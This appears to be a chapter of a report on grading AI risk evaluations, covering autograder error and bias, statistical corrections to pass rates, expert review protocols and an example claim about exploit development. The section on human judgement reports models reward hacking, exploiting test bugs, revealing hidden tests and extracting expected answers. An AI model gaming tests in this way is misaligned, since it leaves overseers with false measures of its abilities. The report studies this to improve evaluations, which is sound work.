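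Another recipe might include all ten steps but put the dough in the oven before leaving it to rise. If the item is "leaves the dough to rise", this recipe still gets full marks. Changing the item to "leaves the dough to rise before baking it" would test the order too. RAND's first study of autograders, described below, lists the order of steps among its unsolved problems in rubric design.

A grader's mistakes do more harm when the rubric has vetoes, because one wrongly applied veto rejects the whole answer. If a rubric has five veto items and the grader wrongly applies each of them to 2% of good answers, independently, it rejects about 10% of good answers. A designer should therefore reserve vetoes for errors that experts agree are fatal.

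### How AISI grades long plans

Pencharz and colleagues describe how AISI grades Long-Form Tasks on a scale of 0 to 10. The grader works up the levels in order and stops at the first requirement the plan doesn't meet, so a single unmet requirement caps the score. For a separate partial score, each requirement is worth 1 to 4 points, depending on its importance and difficulty.

AISI runs the grader ten times on each plan and reports the median, which reduces the effect of occasional odd verdicts. It can also use graders from different model families, so that one family's biases matter less. Neither measure helps if all the graders make the same mistake every time.

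For each task, AISI randomly picked five plans that the autograder had called feasible and gave them to two human experts. In the petunia task, the experts downgraded more than 70% of the plans they checked, usually because the plan relied on a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) when the rubric required it to name a specific one. The experts used the same rubric as the autograder but applied it more strictly.

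Some downgraded plans may still have met the feasibility threshold, so the share of false passes may have been lower than 70%. If every downgraded plan fell below the threshold, and the checked plans were typical, the share of o1-preview's plans that count as feasible would drop from the autograder's 86% to about a quarter.

Pencharz and colleagues suggest that AISI drop the requirement if experts decide that the name doesn't matter, and otherwise state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. Such problems are hard to foresee, because they tend to appear when newer models write more detailed plans. Even after several rounds of revision, the grader sometimes credited a plan with information that wasn't in it, and it couldn't check the plan's facts.

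### RAND's two studies

RAND first tried an autograder on biology protocols. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, asked 11 language models questions about biology and had them write instructions for common laboratory techniques. The autograder gave its highest scores to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. To check it, three biologists with doctorates graded answers to 48 questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 points. In preliminary results, the autograder did as well as the experts, but Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

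One reason for caution is that a single small model, Mistral-7B, wrote all 48 answers. A grader that can spot a weak model's mistakes may miss a strong model's subtler ones.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, reused the 48 answers and added three more sets that people had already graded: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and agents' attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software. They compared five grading methods, using five models as graders. The simplest, "single rubric", puts the instructions, the scale, the task and the answer into one prompt. The other methods rewrite the rubric, split it up or tune the prompt automatically.

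The table shows results for GPT-4.1, the model behind their best autograder. Each figure is the average distance between the autograder's score and the human score, as a percentage of the scale. A dash means they didn't report that combination.

| Method | Essays | HarmBench | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| A model rewrites the rubric first | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
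| A separate prompt for each item | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria split into weighted parts | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Automatic prompt tuning | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was the best method or close to it on every set. Tuning may have failed because it relied on artificial examples that didn't resemble the real answers. But some small models did better with a separate prompt for each item, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%.

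In the study's headline result, the single-rubric method cut error by 9 percentage points on the DNA orders and by 21 to 25 points on HarmBench, compared with baseline autograders. But those baselines also used single-rubric prompts, with weaker models, so the reduction shows the benefit of a stronger grader model. The evidence that simple prompts are better comes instead from comparisons like those in the table.

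Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded the 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. The autograder also took less than a thousandth of the time and money. So it is probably a good replacement for non-expert graders, though three people per task is a very small sample. A benchmark about dangerous biology would normally rely on experts, who are harder to match.

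A small average error can also be misleading. After automatic tuning, four grader models each had an error of exactly 18.8% on the DNA orders. This suggests that all four gave the same scores, perhaps one fixed score for every attempt. If they did use one fixed score, a grader could ignore the transcripts and still be off by an average of only 18.8% of the scale.

### Biases

Averaging over many answers partly cancels a grader's random errors, but not its biases. The largest recent measurement of bias found leniency. In FUSE, a test of chemical and biological misuse, Jin and colleagues compared their grader with three human experts, who agreed closely with one another. The grader ranked the answers similarly to the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for how well models resisted an attacker and 0.63 for how usable their harmful answers were. But its scores on these measures were 23.8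 and 18.4 points higher than the experts' on a 100-point scale.

The first error makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, and the second makes the answers look more dangerous than they are. Jin and colleagues use the grader only to rank models, which makes sense as long as it inflates all their scores equally.

Graders may also reward longer answers regardless of their quality. The *Judge Reliability Harness* tests for this by lengthening or shortening an answer without changing its content. It also rewords answers, changes their layout, and rewrites some so that the correct verdict flips. It tested four grader models on four benchmarks, and none was reliable throughout. On HarmBench and a set of school essays, the graders did worst when only the layout changed, such as by adding blank lines or spaces.

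Graders were also less consistent when scoring essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes-or-no verdicts. In the worst result for reworded essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score 40% of the time. But matching one of six scores is harder than matching one of two verdicts, and the graders' essay scores were on average within half a point of the expected ones. Most of the tests used ten answers, so a single verdict changes a result by ten percentage points.

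Graders that compare two answers side by side can show position bias, favouring an answer because of where it appears, such as first. Evaluators can measure it by swapping the answers and counting how often the verdict changes. Risk benchmarks mostly grade one answer at a time, which avoids the problem.

A grader may also prefer answers from its own model family, as earlier studies have found, but this preference isn't universal. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 graded biology answers from Gemma 3 and from Qwen 2.5, another company's model. Gemma 4 underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy and overestimated Qwen 2.5's, and so did a grader from a third company.

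AISI's *LLM judges on trial* introduces a statistical framework for separating biases like these from noise while still measuring the models. In the full paper, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain each score by who graded the answer and which model wrote it. For one autograder, one human and two models, the equation is:

score tendency = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M + β₃GM

Here G is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, and M is +1 for one model and −1 for the other. The autograder's average leniency is 2β₁, and β₂ reflects the difference between the models. If β₃ isn't zero, the autograder is more generous to one model than to the other, as it would be if it favoured models from its own family. Adding answer length as another term shows whether longer answers get higher scores.

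The framework gives a range for each of these numbers, so a researcher can tell whether there are enough human grades to draw a conclusion. The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show how to look for a bias but not how large it is in practice. A nonzero β₃ doesn't prove favouritism, because the autograder may misinterpret one model's style.

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Evaluators can strip out formatting before grading, replace rating scales with yes-or-no questions, and choose a grader from a different family than the models they test. Taking a majority vote among several graders can also help if their errors are independent. Three such graders, each wrong on 10% of answers, would produce a wrong majority on 2.8%. If they were always wrong on the same answers, the majority would still be wrong on 10%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore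 measures how strongly graders' errors correlate.

### Agreement, sensitivity and specificity

The simplest check on a grader is raw agreement, the share of answers on which it gives the same verdict as a human expert, but this can be misleading when successes are rare. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 answers and finds 20 successes. The grader accepts 18 of the successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so it agrees with the expert on 949 answers, or 94.9%. A program that failed every answer without reading it would agree on 980, or 98%.

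Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *a* is the raw agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if both graders assigned passes at random, each at its usual rate. For the autograder, *e* is 91.6%, so κ is about 0.40. For the program that fails everything, κ is 0. Kappa depends on how common successes are. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were successes and the autograder's accuracy on successes and on failures stayed the same, κ would be 0.85.

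Two other measures don't depend on the mix of answers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true successes that the grader accepts, here 18 of 20, or 0.9. Specificity (Sp) is the share of true failures that it rejects, here 931 of 980, or 0.95. To estimate both, an expert has to label some of the answers that the grader rejected. If experts check only the passes, as in AISI's petunia task, they learn how many passes are false but not how many successes the grader missed.

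Graders with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge a grader. In one of the *Judge Reliability Harness* tests, graders read 16 agent transcripts edited to meet a rubric and 16 edited to violate it. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 15 of the first set and rejected 11 of the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12 and rejected 14, so both got 26 of 32 right. If only 2% of transcripts met the rubric, a grader with Claude's error rates would pass about a third of all transcripts, and one with Gemini's would pass about 14%. The samples are too small to rank the two models.

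### Correcting the pass rate

If evaluators know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true success rate from the rate it reports. As with an execution oracle, the reported rate *q* combines the successes that the grader accepts with the failures that it wrongly accepts. If *p* is the true success rate:

*q* = *p*·Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *q* = *p*(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for *p* gives:

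*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for autograders. That paper and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both trace it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and the grader passes 20% of answers, the estimated true rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. For the grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.95, a true rate of 2% appears as 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067, or 6.7%.

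With that second grader, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. As with execution oracles, false passes most damage claims about rare, dangerous successes. A model that never succeeds would still appear to succeed 5% of the time, and an evaluator could easily mistake that for an early warning.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the 2% case, if the true specificity is 0.95 but the evaluators believe it is 0.97, they will estimate a success rate of 4.3%. If they believe it is 0.93, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

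Var(*p*) = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of answers the autograder scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people labelled to test it. Even with unlimited scored answers, 100 labelled failures give a margin of error of about five percentage points around the 2%. Reducing the margin to 1.6 points takes about 1,000 labelled failures.

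In this example, the number of labelled successes hardly affects the margin, because *p*² is tiny. To get the smallest margin from a fixed number of labels, evaluators would need to label about 36 failures for every success. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

### When error rates differ between models

Lee and colleagues argue that evaluators can apply a grader's measured error rates to a new set of answers, even if the new set has a different share of correct answers. This holds if the grader's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it fails if one model's wrong answers are more convincing than another's.

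Suppose models A and B both succeed 2% of the time. The grader's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but B's failures are more plausible, so its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. The grader therefore passes 6.7% of A's answers and 16.5% of B's. If the evaluators measure specificity only on A's answers and use it to correct both pass rates, they get the right 2% for A but 13.5% for B, which makes B appear nearly seven times as capable as A.

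Fiedler found a real case of this kind using MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the lead each method estimated for Gemma with each of two graders. A negative number means Qwen appeared to be ahead.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
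| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw pass rates put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. In both cases the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked well established. Correcting with separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the grader, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

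This happens because of the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the assumed specificity by 1/J. For Qwen's biology answers, J was 0.38 with one grader and 0.53 with the other. For Gemma 3's answers, J was only 0.09 and 0.18, so the graders barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

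PPI++, the method in the last row, was the only one that correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though it overestimated the lead by about ten points. It starts with the success rate that humans found in a labelled sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's pass rate on all of the model's answers and its pass rate on the sample. The worse the grader is, the smaller the adjustment, so a useless grader barely changes the estimate. However, people have to label a new sample for every model.

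Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, and making a weaker claim if J is low or the difference is large. But a comparison can still be wrong when these values look good. On the mathematics questions, J was moderate for both models and the difference could have been zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet both the raw pass rates and the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead.

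To test the claim that M is more dangerous than last year's model, the evaluators would therefore need expert labels on answers from both. Labels on the older model's answers alone could be misleading if M's failures are harder to recognise, and AISI's experience with increasingly detailed plans suggests they might be.

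## When are human experts needed, and how are graders combined?

Evaluators need expert labels to correct a language model's verdicts, and some outputs can be judged only by an expert. Dev and colleagues consider expert graders the gold standard but note that they are expensive and slow. Most designers can afford experts for only part of the grading and must choose where to use them.

### What people still have to judge

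If a model writes a plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure, nobody should test it by carrying it out, so someone has to predict whether it would work. A language model can compare the plan with a rubric, but the rubric contains only what its writers thought of. A person who has done similar work may recognize a step that looks correct but usually fails in the lab.

Experts also have to judge whether an output is dangerous in context. Instructions for switching off monitoring software are routine for a network administrator, but they could give an intruder a step they lack. The danger depends on what the reader already has and how easily they could find the same instructions elsewhere. A grader that reads only the output can't account for either.

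Finally, a model can pass a task without doing the intended work. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and counted it as cheating when the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A program that checks only the final answer would pass both runs. Whether a strategy is disallowed also depends on how the instructions are interpreted, so a person needs to judge borderline cases.

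Even when an agent passes a test without cheating, its work may be worse than the pass suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm.

### A protocol for expert graders

Some of the best-documented expert grading is in mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and had no published proofs. AI systems had to write proofs, and mathematicians refereed them. The benchmark isn't about risk, but one wrong step can ruin a proof, just as it can ruin a laboratory plan.

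A sound protocol starts by defining the expertise that graders need. "A doctorate in biology" is too broad for grading a virology plan. A better requirement would be experience carrying out the procedure, or a closely related one, in the past few years. The graders should also be independent of the people who built the system. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that when the developers of an AI mathematician tried it on a problem one of them had contributed, they gave the solution to three outside specialists.

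Graders shouldn't know which system wrote an output. *RMA* (2026) recruited mathematicians to assess solutions to First Proof problems in their own fields. It hid the systems' names, randomised the order of the solutions, and assigned at least three experts to each problem. In a risk benchmark, it also makes sense to hide any automatic verdict, because an expert who sees "pass" may check less carefully for mistakes. The designer can add a few plans with deliberate errors and count how many of those errors the experts miss.

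Before the real grading, all the experts should grade the same five or ten outputs, compare their verdicts and clarify the rubric. With a practice session, the graders of AISI's petunia task would probably have asked early on whether a plan had to name a specific vector. As a different kind of rehearsal, First Proof's organisers published a first batch of problems, let anyone work on them for a week without grading the results, and used the experience to design the second batch.

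At least two experts should then grade each output independently and record their verdicts before discussing them. The benefit depends on how the designer combines the verdicts. Suppose each expert wrongly accepts 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 10% | 10% |
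| Both must accept | 1% | 19% |
| Either can accept | 19% | 1% |

If 2% of outputs are successes, about 84% of the outputs that a single expert accepts are failures. When two experts must both accept an output, the share of accepted outputs that are failures falls to 38%. In practice the improvement will be smaller, since experts with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

The protocol also needs a rule, written before grading starts, for combining scores when experts disagree. Suppose two of three experts think a plan would work and give it 1, while the third sees a fatal error and gives it −1. The plan passes under a majority vote, fails if the rule requires a mean of at least 0.5 (its mean is 0.33), and is inconclusive if the rule requires unanimity.

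Evaluators have used several such rules on First Proof problems. For the first batch, *RMA* required a unanimous verdict and called any other result inconclusive. For the second batch, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the referees' recommendations separately from the editorial decisions. For a risk claim, it seems best to have an editor read the experts' reasons and decide, because an expert who has found a fatal error may be right even when outvoted. But the editor can be wrong, so evaluators should publish the original verdicts too.

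In the third batch, in October 2026, a solution passed if the referees' mean score for correctness was at least 0.5 (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Incorrect solutions could score below zero, while blank submissions and admitted partial results got zero. Under this rule, ProofCouncil passed on nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, and three other systems on four, three and none. Negative marks discourage bluffing, but they mix how often a system succeeds with how well it recognises its own failures. For a capability claim, reporting the two separately would be clearer. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

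Graders should record both the type of fault they find and its severity. In First Proof's second batch, referees chose among four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. For the two middle grades, they also noted whether the problem was in the mathematics or the citations, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. A laboratory plan with poor citations may still work, so a single overall grade could hide how dangerous it is.

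### How well experts agree, and what they cost

First Proof gives a rough idea of how often experts agree on difficult material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) started with the 39 solutions from the second batch and, on the organisers' advice, dropped those from one system, whose proofs each contained many errors. It kept a solution only if the referees all rated it essentially flawless or all thought it needed major revisions. This left 16 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

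Assuming the dropped system submitted all ten of its solutions, the referees agreed this clearly on 16 of 29 solutions, or 55%. They agreed on whether a solution should pass at least that often, because the filter also removed solutions that every referee would have accepted with minor revisions.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro allows a similar estimate for software. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken and the agent-assisted review found 200, so the two reviews reached different verdicts on at least 49 tasks. If all 249 were among the 286 flagged tasks, the reviews agreed on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks. Agreement can be higher, as it was among the three experts who checked the grader in the FUSE misuse test.

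Expert grading also takes a lot of labour. First Proof's second batch had two or three referees for each of 39 solutions, so its ten problems needed between 78 and 117 referee reports. Having five engineers review each of 286 flagged tasks requires 1,430 reviews.

Checking an output can easily cost more than producing it. *ProofCouncil* reports that, in the second batch, running its system cost about $350 per problem and a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12. If two referees each spent four hours on a proof at $100 an hour, checking it would cost $800. Better models could widen this gap, because a long, nearly correct proof takes longer to check than an obviously bad one.

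### Experts make mistakes too

Errors can get past expert reviewers, as they did in FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had mathematicians write the problems, and a program grades models by comparing their answers with the mathematicians' own. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

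When Epoch AI later estimated how much of the benchmark current models could solve, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and began a thorough human review.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June, reports errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed the other 12. The hardest tier had a similar error rate, with 19 of its 50 problems (38%) affected.

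If 42% of the problems had already contained errors in 2024, the second reviewers would have noticed only about one in eight of those errors. This estimate is rough because the problem set changed in the meantime and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. One likely reason for the gap is that reading a solution is much easier than solving the problem again. Many of these problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who follows the author's argument can make the same mistake.

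An error in an answer key can fail every model that gets the right answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which repeats Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised all scores and left rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore still fairly useful for comparing models, but it would have been worse for deciding whether a model had reached a fixed threshold.

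The designer can reduce such errors by having a second expert solve each item without seeing the first expert's solution. The designer also has good reason to check the key if several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. Neither method helps much when experts share a mistaken belief about the real world. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and forecasters predicted that about five times as many novices with AI would succeed as actually did. An expert who reads a plan and predicts that it would work is making a similar forecast.

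### A program first, then people

In the simplest combined design, a program grades every run, then reviewers read the full record of each run that passed. They look for shortcuts and mark each pass as genuine, invalid or doubtful. This catches false passes that left evidence in the record, but not shortcuts that left none, such as an answer the model memorised in training. It also leaves every false fail uncorrected, because nobody reads the runs the program rejected.

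METR uses a version of this design to measure time horizons. It launches six runs on each task, or about 1,000 in total, and scores them automatically. Language models and keyword searches then flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers check the flagged runs and decide the final scores. The whole evaluation, including setup and repairs, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

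Reading only flagged runs saves a lot of time but misses some cheating. Suppose 500 runs pass and 50 involved cheating. If the scanners flag 40 of the 50, along with 25 honest runs, reviewers read 65 records instead of 500 and miss 10 cases. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 10, they would have to read about 110 randomly chosen runs from the 435 unflagged ones. The International Network advises evaluators to check their scanners against human labels on a representative sample.

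Reviewers' findings can also improve the tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's 50% time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

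The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended almost entirely on that judgement. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same standard harness, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
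| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without the shortcut, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Leaving those runs out avoids both assumptions, but METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining data did little to constrain the curve for long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

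METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That is reasonable, but it means the time-horizon test contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

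To find out whether the model could have done those tasks without cheating, evaluators would have to close the shortcuts and rerun it, as Cursor did with SWE-bench Pro. METR also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might prevent some of the data from being lost.

### A model grader with a human audit

When there are too many open-ended answers for people to read, a language model can grade all of them and experts can audit a random sample. The experts grade both accepted and rejected answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the evaluators use the results to correct the overall pass rate.

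An audit catches a grader that is consistently too generous or too harsh. It doesn't correct individual verdicts outside the sample, which is acceptable if the claim is about a rate but a serious problem if a single output could change the decision. For example, if the grader has wrongly rejected 3 working plans among 1,000 outputs, an audit of 50 randomly chosen outputs has only a 14% chance of including any of them.

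### Escalating the difficult cases

Evaluators can send experts only the outputs where a grading mistake is most likely or would matter most. A language model first grades each output several times, or several models each grade it once. Evaluators then send an output to two experts if the verdicts differ, if the score is close to the pass mark, or if accepting the output would change the decision. If the experts disagree, evaluators apply the rule in the protocol.

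Sending the outputs that graders find difficult to experts catches mistakes on those outputs, but misses the mistakes that graders make consistently. Suppose a grader is wrong on 80 of 1,000 outputs, and the 100 it escalates include 50 of its mistakes. Even if the experts correct all 50, 30 mistakes remain among the 900 outputs that no expert has read. The designer should therefore have the experts also review a random sample of the 900, without telling them which outputs were escalated and which were sampled.

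Epoch's revision of FrontierMath followed a similar order, but reviewers checked the problems rather than the models' answers. AI helped flag suspicious problems, which people then reviewed thoroughly. A third of the problems were first flagged as having fatal errors, and the final share with errors was 42%. The later review may have found more errors, or the larger figure may include less serious ones.

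### Trying a small sample for real

Experts and language models may all accept a plan for the same bad reason, and the only way to find out is to carry out some of the plans. For laboratory work, the designer randomly picks a few plans for a harmless stand-in task and gives them to skilled staff who don't know the graders' scores. For hacking, the designer takes an attack that succeeded on one practice network and repeats it on a second one, built by someone else.

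The sample should also include rejected plans, because trying only accepted ones can reveal false passes but not false rejections. It should be random, because if the team tries only the most impressive plans, a success shows that a model can produce a working plan but not how often it does.

Such checks are expensive, so the samples are usually tiny. If ten accepted plans all work, the true share of working plans could still be as low as 74%. When a plan fails, the cause may be a mistake by the person carrying it out rather than a flaw in the plan, and repeating the procedure helps to tell which. Even a perfect result is weak evidence about how novices would do, or about the dangerous procedure itself.

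### Choosing a grader

Designers should decide what they want to measure before they choose a grader, because automating early can push them towards measuring abilities that a machine can easily score. The International Network advises them to make the decision to automate an explicit step and to ask whether automation would distort what they are measuring.

The choice of grader can determine which problems go into a test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read AI-written proofs each time. This is a sensible way to test many systems, but it excludes problems that only a written proof would settle. First Proof includes such problems, which is partly why it has ten problems per batch while FrontierMath has 338.

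Designers can sometimes automate the grading without giving up the harder tasks. For another set, of 68 problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a language in which a program can check a proof. People then only have to check once that each problem's formal statement matches the original, which is much less work than refereeing every attempt. But a mistake in a statement affects every attempt at that problem, and Epoch cautions that the 18 statements it had AI write may contain errors.

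Once the designer knows what to measure, four questions help to choose the grader.

1. Does success leave a trace that a program can check? If so, use a program, and have people review the passes if the system could have taken a shortcut. If not, experts or a language model have to read the outputs.

2. Which is worse, a false pass or a false fail? If the claim is that a system can do something, reviewers should spend most of their time on the passes. If the claim is that it cannot, they should spend it on the failures. The answer also determines how sure an expert should be before accepting an output. Let *A* be the cost of a false pass and *B* the cost of a false fail. To keep the expected cost lowest, the expert should accept an output when its chance of being a real success is above *A*/(*A* + *B*). If missing a dangerous plan is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, that chance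 is 10%.

3. How many outputs are there? Two experts who each need an hour per plan can grade 60 plans in 120 hours of work. For 5,000 plans they would need 10,000 hours, so a language model has to do most of the grading and experts can only audit it or take the escalated cases.

4. Can experts agree? The designer can find out by having two experts grade about 30 outputs before building anything else. If they can't agree, a language model won't solve the problem, because there are no reliable labels to check it against.

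The answers for three possible tests of model M might look like this:

| | Taking over practice networks | Writing plans for a harmless laboratory task | Writing persuasive scam emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable trace | The random code | None until someone carries out the plan | None until someone reads the email |
| Claim | M can do it | M cannot do it | M does it better than last year's model |
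| Worse error | False pass | False fail | Errors that favour one model |
| Outputs | 200 runs | 60 plans | 4,000 emails |
| Expert agreement | Seldom an issue | Good after training | Probably poor |
| Grader | A program, with people reading every pass | Two experts per plan, who discuss any plan that either accepts, and a laboratory check of a few | Consenting volunteers who react to a sample from each model, and a language model for the rest if its scores predict their reactions |

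If experts still disagree after they have clarified the rubric, the designer can split the criterion into narrower questions, such as whether a plan names the right enzyme. Experts often find it easier to agree on narrower questions, but splitting the criterion can also shift the benchmark towards what is easy to score. Alternatively, the designer can report the disagreement. If both experts accept 20% of M's plans and at least one of them accepts 50%, the report would give the success rate as "between 20% and 50%, depending on the expert".

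## What does a complete design look like, from objective to reported result?

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who can turn that information into a working attack can use it on every machine that doesn't have the fix yet. Suppose the developer of model M worries that M could do this alone and for very little money. The developer has to decide whether to offer M's full hacking abilities to every customer or only to vetted security firms. M and all its results are invented for illustration, but the figures on patching and on published benchmarks are real.

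Stated as a complete capability claim, the worry is that M can turn a newly published serious flaw in open-source server software into a working attack within three days of publication, in more than 10% of runs. The claim covers M running by itself in an ordinary agent program with its safeguards off, at a cost of at most $200 a run. At a 10% success rate, a working attack would cost at most $2,000 on average, which the developer considers cheap enough for ordinary criminals.

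### How long do attackers have?

The original worry was that M could produce an attack before most organisations install the fix. How long installation takes depends on what one measures. In Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*). In records that the security company Qualys supplied for the same study, the median time from detection to closure was only 9 days (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The two medians are probably so far apart because an organisation with a hundred affected machines may fix a typical one in nine days and the last one weeks later.

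The Qualys records cover flaws that a US government catalogue lists as already used by attackers. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35% of the affected instances were still open. Organisations presumably take longer to fix flaws that attackers have not yet used.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set the strictest deadline in new rules for federal agencies, issued in June 2026. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets at least three of four conditions. One is that attackers can automate its use. At the one agency CISA analysed, about 1% of flaws would fall under the three-day rule. iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* reports that agencies get two weeks for many other flaws and up to two months for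 the least serious.

The developer chose a limit of three days because an attack developed in that time would be ready before most organisations had patched, on any of these measures. A strict limit suits a claim that M can do something. Three days would be too short to show that M cannot do it, because an attack that took M a week would still be ready before many organisations had patched.

Human attackers are fast too. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time between a patch and the first attack was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. A few flaws that attackers used months early can lower the average a lot, so this doesn't show that most attacks come before the patch. Mandiant, the security firm behind the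 2025 estimate, doesn't attribute that year's breaches mainly to AI (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). If attackers are already using a flaw when the software's maker announces it, M adds little by producing another attack, so the developer leaves such flaws out of the test.

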